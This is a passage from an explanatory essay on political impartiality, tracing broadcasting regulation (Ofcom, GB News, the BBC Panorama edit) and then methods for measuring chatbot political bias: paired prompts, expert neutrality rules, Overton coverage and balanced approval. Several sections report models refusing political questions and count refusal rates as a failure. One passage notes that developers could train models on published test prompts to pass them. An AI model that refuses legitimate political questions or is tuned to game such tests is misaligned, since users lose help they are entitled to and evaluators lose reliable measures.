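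This flexibility means someone has to decide what is due. Under Ofcom's guidance, the answer may depend on the type of channel and what its audience is likely to expect. That makes sense for a comedy show, but it is risky for political programmes, since a broadcaster could justify presenting only one side by saying its audience expects it.

GB News, a channel whose presenters include several right-wing politicians, has tested the rule. Ofcom found that the channel had broken the code by letting Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP, present news on his own show. In February 2025 the High Court overturned Ofcom's decisions because it had applied a rule about news programmes to a current-affairs programme. The court did not have to decide whether Rees-Mogg had treated anyone unfairly.

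In 2026, a former head of standards at Ofcom accused the regulator of a "two tier" approach to GB News, and ministers said they were exploring what to do about MPs who also work as presenters (Mortimer, 2026, *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News*). In October, an MP asked Ofcom's new chair, Ian Cheshire, whether the regulator was too lenient. He replied by encouraging two of Ofcom's critics to set up a left-wing version of GB News. Barnett (2026) argues in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality* that the regulator has misunderstood the law.

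In the reply, Cheshire treats impartiality as something a whole market can supply. Two partisan channels might balance each other nationally, but a viewer who watches only one gets no benefit from the other. The same would be true of a country with one chatbot for conservatives and another for liberals.

The BBC moved the section on impartiality ahead of the one on accuracy in the 2025 edition of its guidelines, Broadcast reported in *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. Tim Davie, the director-general, called impartiality the corporation's "very essence", according to Documentary magazine. He resigned that November after a leaked memo criticised an edition of the programme *Panorama*. Its makers had joined two passages that Donald Trump delivered nearly an hour apart in his speech of 6 January 2021, so that he seemed to be directly urging the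 crowd to go to the Capitol and fight. The BBC apologised for the edit.

Trump had spoken all the words in the clip, but viewers could not see what the editors had cut. His supporters took the edit as proof of partiality, while the BBC called it an error of judgment. Either way, checking the clip for accuracy against the full recording would have caught the problem without anyone first having to establish the programme-makers' motives.

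### Stating a view and still being fair

If impartiality depends on method, a speaker should be able to announce an opinion and remain impartial. The education researcher Thomas Kelly argued in 1986 that schoolteachers can do this. A teacher can keep controversial issues out of the classroom, teach one view as correct, or lead a fair discussion without revealing an opinion. Kelly preferred a fourth approach, which he called committed impartiality. The teacher says what she thinks, makes sure competing views get a fair hearing, and welcomes criticism of her own. Her pupils see how an adult can hold a view and still take objections to it seriously.

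Such a teacher fails the unclassifiability standard as soon as she states her opinion. Whether she is impartial depends on how she runs the discussion and marks the work. Suppose she supports lowering the voting age, and gives an average mark of 68 to essays that agree with her and 61 to essays that do not. If a colleague who doesn't care about the question gives both groups the same average, the teacher's opinion has probably affected her marking. If the colleague finds the same gap, the essays on the teacher's side were probably better. Hiding her opinion would not have changed either result.

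Disclosure might still have changed the essays, because some pupils will write what they think the teacher wants to read, even if she would have marked them fairly. Audiences can also react the opposite way. When researchers warned people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it became less persuasive, even though it was arguing for what most economists believe. Disclosure is compatible with impartiality, but it can make some people defer to the speaker and others stop listening.

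### One model, millions of readers

The comparison with journalism holds for what impartiality is, but securing it is different for a chatbot, partly because of scale. Suppose 100 reporters each leave out an inconvenient fact in one story out of ten, with half of them favoring the left and half the right. Their omissions roughly cancel out across the paper, and colleagues who disagree can catch some of them before publication. A chatbot that leaves out such facts equally often, but always to the same side's benefit, will do so in 100,000 of every million answers. Real newsrooms lean too, so their omissions never cancel out completely. But Lowery's remedy of hiring people who notice different things has no direct equivalent when a single model writes every answer.

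Concentration can also make a fault easier to fix. An editor has to persuade each of the 100 reporters to change, whereas a developer who finds the fault may be able to correct it in every later answer.

Chatbots are also harder for readers to check than newspapers. Anyone can compare a newspaper with its rival, or one reporter's work with a colleague's on the same subject. Lippmann and Merz could read everything the Times had printed about Russia. A chatbot's answers are private and differ from user to user, so no outsider can read them all. Lowery's rule of judging only the published work is hard to apply to a chatbot because most of its answers are never published.

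Scale also weakens the case for a chatbot disclosing its opinions. Kelly's teacher tells perhaps 30 pupils what she thinks, and next year they will have a different teacher. If one chatbot told everyone who asked what it thought about abortion, the same opinion would reach millions of people with no colleague to contradict it. This is a reason for a model to withhold even sound opinions, whether or not doing so makes it seem unbiased.

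The case for disclosing methods is stronger. Baron wants newspapers to show readers the documents, data and recordings behind a story because he assumes people will not simply believe it. A chatbot could list the pages it read but did not use, as well as those it cited, and state whether the user's earlier conversations affected the answer. Users could then check some of the choices that a finished answer does not show.

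A tester can also ask a chatbot for a story, change the senator's party in the request, ask again in a new conversation and compare the two answers. An editor cannot do this with a reporter, who would remember writing the first story and know the senator's real party.

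## Giving mirrored requests equal treatment

A procedural standard of impartiality requires an AI to treat two requests alike when they differ only in their political side. Testers call such requests paired prompts and compare the AI's answers to them. One answer may defend a tax and the other attack it, but both should show the same effort and care.

Comparing how an AI treats mirrored requests is closer to Gert's definition than guessing which side it is on. If changing the side in a request reliably changes how the AI treats it, the side has influenced the treatment. Ben, the economist who withheld his finding on the minimum wage, would fail this test because he would have published the finding if the other party had raised the wage. Anna would pass, even though readers can guess her side.

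### What else changes with the side

Research on algorithmic fairness has a more exact version of this idea. In 2017 Matt Kusner and three colleagues called a decision counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group.

Kusner and his colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Suppose aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents, while people of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges people of that race, even if it doesn't ask about race. If a tester changes only the race on an application, the price stays the same and the insurer looks fair. Their test would also change whatever the person's race had influenced, including the colour of the car, and then the price might change. This requires a causal model, an account of which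 facts about a person affect which others.

Paired prompts usually change only a few words, such as a senator's party. That is enough for a story about an invented senator. It is less clear what the change means for a real senator, because a Republican who had been a Democrat would have a different voting record.

A tester who swaps sides one request at a time can also miss partiality in how a policy was chosen. The judge who tosses coins to help landlords would still toss one if the landlord and tenant in a dispute changed places. A chatbot that refused every political question out of fear of one party would also treat both requests in each pair the same way, so the tester has to count refusals separately.

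### Anthropic's 1,350 pairs

Anthropic has reported paired-prompt tests of its models since February 2025. It ran them by hand at first, then released an automated version that November. The automated version has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, which works out to one pair per combination. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The tasks include persuasive essays, funny stories, and questions about what research supports a position or whether the model would support it.

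The model responds to both prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the responses on three criteria. The first is even-handedness, which means that both responses are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The second is whether a response acknowledges opposing perspectives, for example with a caveat, and the third is whether the model refuses.

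The grader's rating is a probability, which Anthropic converts to a yes or no at a threshold of 0.5. A score of 95% for even-handedness therefore means that about 68 of the 1,350 pairs failed, not that the answers were 95% alike. The score also doesn't show which side the failures disadvantaged. A model whose 68 failures all disadvantaged conservatives would get the same score as one whose failures were evenly divided, though only the first would appear to favor one party.

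Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness at 97%, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Meta's Llama 4 (66%). Anthropic regards the top four as about equal. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives most often, in 46% of its answers, and Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the other companies' models. The Claude models ran with the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make a noticeable difference.

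A Claude model was also grading Claude, so Anthropic had other models grade a sample. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Because most pairs pass, graders would often agree by chance. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time.

GPT-5 and Claude sometimes graded the same pair differently. According to the appendix that Anthropic published with the results, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people had different views. Claude failed such pairs because that answer had not done what the user asked. A grader that accepts such an answer rewards the same sort of ritual that Tuchman found in newsrooms.

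Anthropic also acknowledges that the test mainly covers American politics, gives every topic equal weight however much the public cares about it, and is based on one answer to one short prompt. The test could not have detected the effect of memory in the Princeton audit.

### Scores in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. It also said it was working with three outside groups, including the Foundation for American Innovation, on a broader review of how its models handle political conversations and free expression.

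Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives results with and without the system prompt. Without it, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness and refused 2.1% of the prompts, while its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 94.9% and refused 5.1%. The improvement in even-handedness came from humorous stories that argue a political position and from attempts to persuade the user. Mythos 5 had evidently been less even-handed when it joked or persuaded, which a test of only factual questions would not have shown.

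Other researchers can run the test because Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the prompts on newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% and GPT-5.5 scored 90%, but Grok 4.3 scored 53%, compared with 96% for Grok 4 six months earlier. The drop may reflect a change in the model, but the testers and the grader were also different, and Anthropic had run Grok 4 with its system prompt.

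### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that varies how the user talks. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal, and emotionally charged conservative. In the charged versions on immigration, the user either complains of "racist border militarization" or says that the country is being invaded.

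GPT-5 grades each answer by itself, from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five kinds of bias, which OpenAI calls axes:

- User invalidation is dismissing the user's viewpoint in ways that go beyond disagreeing about facts, such as putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation is repeating and amplifying the user's political stance.
- Personal political expression is presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
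- Asymmetric coverage is emphasising one perspective where several are legitimate and the user did not ask for one side.
- Political refusal is declining to engage without a valid reason.

OpenAI tests whether mirrored requests get equal treatment by comparing scores across the five versions. Its models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

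The GPT-5 models had average bias scores about 30% lower than earlier models. Of the earlier models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether one is unbiased.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The company notes that most responses have nothing to do with politics. If 5% of responses were political, up to one in 500 of those could show signs of bias. The test does not cover web search.

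### Rules for each kind of question

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) doubt that one definition of neutrality can suit every request. They interviewed experts from fields such as journalism, law and intelligence analysis about how they judge AI answers to questions about the news. They used the interviews to build a flowchart in which a rater first identifies the kind of prompt and then applies the rules for that kind.

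If a user asks for an argument for one position, writing it faithfully counts as neutral and refusing counts as a failure. If a question contains a false premise, the answer must correct it without overcorrecting. If a user asks what somebody should do, the answer must be balanced and not steer the reader. Under these rules, the same one-sided essay could be neutral as a reply to a user who requested it and biased as a reply to one who asked what somebody should do.

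Each rule comes with examples that pass and fail, and with tests in which raters remove or substitute words. Under one rule, an answer may call an issue nuanced only if the answer's content is complex. A rater could delete the sentence "This is a nuanced issue" and see whether the rest still offers more than one view. Another rule concerns uneven attribution. If supporters "explain" and critics "claim" in an answer, a rater could swap the verbs and check whether the sentence now seems slanted the other way. These tests need only one answer, so raters can use them even when nobody can write a mirrored prompt.

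Two experts independently judged whether about 160 answers were neutral. Their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which was above the researchers' minimum of 0.67. They agreed less, at 0.65, on whether the answers that failed leaned left, right or neither way. The difference is well within the margin of error, and three options are harder to agree on than two. But the results don't support the idea that experts can identify a side more reliably than they can judge whether an answer is neutral.

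An automated judge built from the rules also matched the experts' verdicts on neutrality fairly well, scoring 0.86 on F1, which falls if the judge misses cases or raises false alarms. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that a different panel might have set different standards. They also settle every disagreement with a single verdict, which hides cases where experts reasonably disagree.

Forum AI argues that companies cannot credibly assess their own models. It builds evaluations for customers, so it has an interest in that argument, though this does not make the argument wrong. It also keeps its prompts secret so that developers cannot train models to pass. Anthropic publishes its prompt pairs, so a developer could train on them, but critics can check whether they are fair.

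### Equal help from a model with a side

A model can help both sides equally and still reveal a side when someone asks what it thinks. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that in the Washington Post's June 2026 test, OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. It favoured abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer healthcare. AInauten's article of the same title (2026) names the model as GPT-5.5. The same model passed 90% of Anthropic's pairs of mirrored requests when Phan and colleagues ran them.

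These results are compatible. GPT-5.5 might write equally good essays for and against the electoral college, then recommend abolishing it when a user asks whether the country should keep it. An observer would soon guess the model's side from its answers to the Post, but might never guess it from pairs of essays.

The Post limited each answer to 30 words, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. The limit probably encouraged one-sided answers but did not make them unavoidable, because Gemini usually included both sides. Results can differ on longer tasks, as in the Swedish study, where OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts.

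### Unequal help from a model without a visible side

Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and, separately, to criticise Islam. For Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm, from covering up abuse to political authoritarianism. For Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws, governments and extremist movements, while stressing how varied Muslims are. Either answer could seem reasonable on its own, and neither expresses support for a party, so a reader would notice the difference only by comparing them.

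Phan and colleagues call this covert political bias and measure it with 50 pairs of counterpart topics, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. The model argues for and against each topic. To score Sentiment Consistency, an AI judge compares the paired answers for differences in rhetoric, using a list of 38 techniques such as leaving out inconvenient facts and presenting one side's most extreme members as typical. A second score, Helpfulness Consistency, reflects how fully the model carries out the requests. The table compares these scores with the same models' results on Anthropic's pairs.

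| Model | Anthropic's pairs | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The four models rank in the same order on the first two measures, but their scores differ widely between the two, partly because one measure is stricter. Anthropic's 2025 post warned that the more features a test compares, the fewer models will pass. If the word "although" had to come at the same point in both answers, for example, hardly any pair would pass. A model's percentage therefore depends heavily on how strict the test is, so 91% on one test does not contradict 40.5% on another.

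Helpfulness Consistency measures average helpfulness rather than consistency, because the judge grades each answer separately and the researchers average the grades. A model that helped one side fully and the other not at all would get about the same score as one that half helped both, even though only the first treats the sides unequally. To detect that difference, an evaluator would need to compare the grades within each pair.

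The researchers need both scores because a model can easily improve either one on its own. If it hedges every answer, its rhetoric will be consistent but its answers won't be very useful. If it agrees with whatever each prompt suggests, it will be helpful but may manipulate everyone. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, Sentiment Consistency rose and Helpfulness Consistency fell by about as much.

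They then used both goals to train Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. Its Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. Its score on Anthropic's pairs also rose, from 82% to 98%, even though those prompts differ considerably from the training prompts. A model can therefore treat mirrored requests more equally without giving vaguer answers.

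### Prompts that only look like mirrors

The two prompts in a pair often don't deserve the same treatment, although all of this assumes they do. In OpenAI's examples on immigration, the mildly liberal prompt asks why conservatives oppose immigrants coming across the southern border, and the mildly conservative one asks about the biggest costs of an open border. The first calls for an explanation of people's motives and the second for an assessment of a policy, so differences between the answers would be weak evidence of bias.

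Christianity and Islam are not exact counterparts in the United States either. GPT-5.5 may have been more careful about Islam because Muslims are a small minority there, regardless of which party benefits. A tester could check by asking for a criticism of Mormonism, a minority religion whose American members mostly vote Republican. If the model were as careful as it was with Islam, minority status would be the better explanation. If it criticized Mormonism as freely as Christianity in general, that explanation would look weak. Some conservatives might still object to a rule that protects only minorities, but they would be disputing the rule, not whether the model applied it equally.

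The designers protect against mismatched prompts mainly by using many varied pairs. Averaging over 1,350 pairs helps when the mismatches are random, because a prompt that is slightly too hard on one side will roughly offset one that is too hard on the other side. It does not help if the prompt writers consistently make one side's requests more hostile or harder to fulfil. Anthropic acknowledges that very different measures of bias might produce quite different results. Phan and colleagues say that their topics and list of techniques would probably need adapting outside Western politics.

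Testers can make two requests more comparable by changing fewer details between them. For example, they can ask for a story about an invented senator caught taking a bribe, then change one word to switch the senator's party. Almost any consistent difference between the stories would be suspicious. But such a pair doesn't test how the model handles abortion or taxes, where the two sides want different things for different reasons.

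### Equal depth for unequal evidence

Equal treatment can be wrong even when two requests mirror each other exactly. Suppose one user asks what research shows that humans are warming the climate, and another asks what research shows that they are not. Anthropic's grader checks whether both answers offer evidence of similar strength, but the research is not equally strong. A model would create false balance by making the two cases look equal, and it might lose marks for presenting them accurately.

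A rule to present both sides can also produce arguments that few people want. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument for conquest. The Decoder objects that some of the right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

Anthropic can reply that it also asks Claude to be accurate, but the score doesn't distinguish failures caused by bias from those caused by reporting unequal evidence. A developer who rewarded a model for higher scores might teach it to exaggerate the weaker case.

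Phan and colleagues say their training affects only positions contested between left and right, not consensus positions. But for half of its prompts, the training gives the highest reward to a helpful answer midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample, both written by an AI. On the causes of climate change, that midpoint could be far from what the evidence supports. The researchers also warn that if the samples are lopsided, the trained model will learn a lopsided idea of balance.

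Goldfarb and colleagues have a more direct answer. Their rules treat presenting weak evidence as equal to strong evidence as a failure of neutrality, so a rater can mark down an answer that does this. Raters must know the evidence to do so, and the researchers have not yet published a validation of the part of their system that checks facts.

Another remedy is to pair claims by the strength of the evidence instead of by topic. A tester could ask whether childhood vaccines cause autism and whether nuclear power kills more people than coal per unit of electricity. The evidence is clearly against both claims, but distrust of vaccines is now more common on the American right, and distrust of nuclear power on the left. A chatbot that flatly rejected one claim and called the other an open question would treat the sides unequally, however long its answers were. The tester would first have to establish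 that the evidence against each claim is about equally strong, and partisans who accept one of the claims may disagree.

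## Representing every side so that each approves

A chatbot can treat mirrored requests alike and still misrepresent both sides. If its essays for and against gun control are equally long, polite and shallow, they may pass a test with paired prompts, but gun owners and gun control campaigners could both complain that the chatbot missed their point. Another way to judge an answer is to ask people on each side whether it represents them fairly. Sanger's policy for Nupedia had a similar requirement.

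### The Ideological Turing Test

In a 2011 post for the economics website Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan described the Ideological Turing Test, which tests whether someone can represent an opposing view. In Alan Turing's original test, a computer passes if a judge who converses with it cannot reliably tell it from a human. In Caplan's version, a person passes by stating an opposing view so well that people who hold it take them for one of their own.

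Caplan was responding to Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, who had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. Caplan suspected that the reverse was true among academics. Economics students have to learn Krugman's Keynesian arguments, but they can finish a doctorate without learning any libertarian ones.

Caplan proposed an experiment to settle it. He would join five liberals with doctorates in the social sciences in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers voting. If the readers guessed at random, about a sixth of them would pick the impostor, so an impostor would pass by getting no more than about 17% of the votes.

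The impostor in this design imitates a view that the judges hold. That matters because people are easier to fool about views they don't hold. One of Caplan's readers commented that a liberal pretending to be a conservative could probably fool other liberals much more easily than conservatives.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin tried the test by writing out liberal arguments, and more readers thought he had failed than passed. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), Somin partly blames the set-up, since readers knew he was a libertarian and were on their guard. He also thinks that using little aggressive rhetoric counted against him. A chatbot would have the same two problems. Even if it had every argument right, judges might recognise its prose style or notice that it was calmer than most people who hold the view.

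### What the two tests reward

Both the Ideological Turing Test and the unclassifiability standard require that observers be unable to tell what the speaker believes, but in Caplan's test the speaker presents one side's view. A chatbot could pass his test for both liberals and conservatives by writing two essays, each of which obviously takes a side.

Vagueness can hide which side an AI is on, but it doesn't help the AI pass Caplan's test. A chatbot that says only that people disagree about abortion for many reasons gives no clue to its side, but no opponent of abortion would explain their own view that way. A teacher who tells her class that she supports lowering the voting age reveals her side, but she could still pass Caplan's test if she explained the case against it as well as opponents do.

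Passing the test shows that a speaker understands the opposing view, or at least how its supporters talk. Econlib calls the ability "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". The symptom is fallible because the test measures what people can do, not what they usually do. A good lobbyist learns the other side's arguments thoroughly in order to defeat them, but leaves them out of press releases. Similarly, a chatbot that can argue like a conservative on request may give only liberal arguments when a user asks an ordinary question.

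Exact imitation can also conflict with accuracy. Most people support some of their political views with bad arguments and wrong figures, and a chatbot that corrected these errors might be easier to tell apart from a real supporter. Testers can reduce this problem by comparing the chatbot with a view's most able supporters, whose arguments contain fewer errors.

### Neutrality as a matter of degree

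Some researchers doubt that any answer can treat every side neutrally. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and offer several reasons why no AI can achieve it:

- Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares.
- A moderate position is still a position.
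- Taking no position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can confirm that a speaker is neutral, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the speaker's intentions are hidden.

They add that AI models learn from data that people produced and selected, and that a model whose answers are neutral on average may still give a particular user a biased one.

These arguments count more against neutrality than against impartiality as Gert defines it. An impartial speaker may give an answer that helps the stronger side, as long as the speaker did not choose the answer to help that side. The point about moderates applies to a chatbot that recommends a compromise, but less clearly to one that recommends nothing. Intentions are hard to discern, which is a problem for Gert's definition too, although paired prompts can reveal some influences. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge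 that one form of neutrality may be possible for people who already accept values such as tolerance.

They still propose eight ways for developers to approximate neutrality, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole AI system and one to the market.

| Approximation | What it involves | Main cost |
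|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The AI declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | The AI gives related information without answering | The user may be confused, and the information may imply a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | The AI presents all reasonable viewpoints | Answers are long, and someone must define "reasonable" |
| Output transparency | The AI labels a biased answer as biased | The bias still reaches the user |
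| Uniform neutrality | The AI responds consistently to all users and across similar topics | Answers are generic |
| Reflective neutrality | The AI mirrors each user's own leaning | Users hear less from the other side |
| System transparency | The developer documents the AI's biases | The biases can still sway users |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many AI systems with different biases compete | Users may get contradictory answers |

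Some of these approximations are incompatible. Uniform neutrality means ignoring a user's politics, while reflective neutrality means copying them. When ChatGPT's memory moved its answers towards each voter's own party, ChatGPT became more neutral in the reflective sense and less neutral in the uniform sense.

The right approximation also depends on the question. Fisher and colleagues tested models that were current in early 2025. On political opinions, they mostly wanted several viewpoints, and GPT-4o gave several 99.3% of the time. They wanted direct answers about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as freedom from slavery, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers.

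### Counting the viewpoints in an answer

If neutrality comes in degrees, someone has to measure it. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure how much of the Overton window an answer covers. The Overton window is the range of views that count as reasonable in public debate. A view belongs in it if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. For each question,

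coverage = viewpoints the answer represents ÷ viewpoints in the window.

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions, so a model that represented every viewpoint every time would score 1.

The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and asked each three of 60 questions. Participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on whether they agreed with other participants' statements. A program then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group rated it at least 4 on average. The people who held a view decided whether an answer represented it, much as believers act as judges in Caplan's test.

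Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on gun control using this method. An answer that represented only the call for stricter laws, which about 61% of participants held, and a mixed position, which about 5% held, would score 2/6, or 0.33. They also calculate a score that weights each viewpoint by its share of the population, and the same answer would get about 0.66.

The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, so a typical answer left most viewpoints unrepresented. The score would be only 0.69 even if a viewpoint counted as covered whenever any of the eight models represented it. On the weighted measure, a model that represented only the most common view on each question would score 0.52, higher than seven of the eight models. This last result may partly reflect the method, because people in a large group can differ about whether an answer represents them, which makes an average of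 4 harder to reach.

Coverage and perceived slant may conflict. The researchers compared seven models' scores with Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's ratings of slant on the same 15 questions. The models that covered more viewpoints tended to look more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on these questions but ranked as the second most slanted model in the earlier survey. A bland answer can avoid looking slanted by omitting minority views that some readers might take as a sign of bias. But with only seven models, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

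Coverage also depends on the information the chatbot has about the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models cover a narrower range of views once the user's belief is revealed. A test that uses only anonymous questions would not detect this narrowing.

### The Washington Post's count

In June 2026, The Washington Post also tested which sides AI models represented, using the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's survey. A reporter, rather than people who held the views, marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. When asked about *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that loosened limits on corporate spending in elections, OpenAI's model said the ruling should be overturned, while Google's and Anthropic's each presented opposing views.

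The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments ranged from 80% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to The Decoder, it was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, and on transgender rights it gave only the right-leaning position.

The models' positions were fairly stable. Schaul, the reporter who ran the test, asked every question five times and had an AI model sort the answers. Its sorting matched Schaul's own in 98% of cases. But which sides appear in an answer is a poor measure of how well the answer represents them. An answer with a strong argument for abolishing the death penalty and a weak one for keeping it would count as presenting both sides. The 30-word limit also left hardly any room to represent either side well.

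### Maximum equal approval

Adding a viewpoint can never lower an answer's OvertonScore, but it makes the answer longer and may annoy people who hold a different view. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of neutrality that takes these drawbacks into account. Under this definition, called maximum equal approval, the neutral answer to a controversial question is the one that opposing groups approve of equally, at the highest level they can reach together.

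For a question x and a possible answer y, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two groups' approval of the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, written P(x), if no other answer would raise one group's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer y* is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the groups:

y* = the y in P(x) that minimises |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|.

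Imagine three answers to a question about school vouchers. Supporters and opponents both give a refusal an approval score of 0.3 and a balanced explanation 0.7. Supporters give an essay in favour of vouchers 0.75, and opponents give it 0.45. The refusal has no gap, but it is not on the frontier because both groups prefer the explanation. The essay is on the frontier, but its gap is 0.3. Only the explanation is on the frontier and has no gap. Stray and colleagues give refusal as an example of an answer that could have no slant and still fail to maximise approval.

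The definition also excludes pandering, because both groups have to rate the same answer. A chatbot that gave each user an essay arguing only for their own side would probably please both groups more than a balanced explanation would, but neither essay would do well with the other side.

The researchers justify the definition by arguing, from the study of conflict mediation, that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides. They think one source that everyone trusts is better than rival sources each trusted by one faction. They also expect that requiring both sides' approval will catch answers that mislead with true statements, because readers should object both to weak arguments for their own side and to manipulative arguments for the other. If so, nobody would need to define manipulation in general.

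### What 7,434 Americans approved of

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and deportation. They made 200 prompts from Reddit questions about these issues, some neutral and some angry. Five models answered every prompt in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer gave each side one short paragraph of equal length and ended by describing the trade-offs without choosing a side. This made eight answers to each prompt, or 1,600 in total.

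The 7,434 participants stated their own position on four issues and rated one answer about each, without knowing which model wrote it. The main measure was how strongly they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response". The scale counts "agree" as 0.75 and "neither agree nor disagree" as 0.5, so a score of 0.68 means mild approval on average, not that 68% of people approved.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Share of issues on which it was the most neutral answer |
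|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude's default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini's default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama's default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Conservative argument (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Liberal argument (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. GPT's default answers had the largest liberal lean, but the same model wrote the balanced answer when the researchers asked for one. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

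Grok's default answers show why equal approval is not enough. Their average approval gap was only 0.01, but they reached the frontier on just one issue, because an answer that both sides liked better was nearly always available. Leanings on different issues also cancelled out in the average. Liberals liked Grok's answers better on abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives liked them better on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

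People approved of a balanced answer slightly less than an argument for their own side, by about 0.06 on average for each side, and rated it almost equally fair. But approval fell much more on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving money from the police to social services.

The researchers attribute these large drops to people disapproving of any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". One side's paragraph may also have been weaker, since equal length does not guarantee equal quality. Some of the drop might be because each side had up to 150 words in the one-sided version and only a short paragraph in the balanced one.

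The study compares a balanced format with default answers, but only GPT wrote in the balanced format, so the study does not show which company's model could do best with the same instructions. Participants were rating answers to other people's questions, and someone who has asked a chatbot for advice may have less patience with a summary of both sides.

### When one side is harder to please

Equal approval is a fair target only if both sides use the scale roughly the same way. Suppose conservatives distrust AI and rate every answer 0.1 lower than liberals would rate an equally good one. An answer that represented both sides equally well might then score 0.6 with conservatives and 0.7 with liberals. To close the gap, a developer would have to make the answer more conservative, so conservatives would benefit from distrusting AI.

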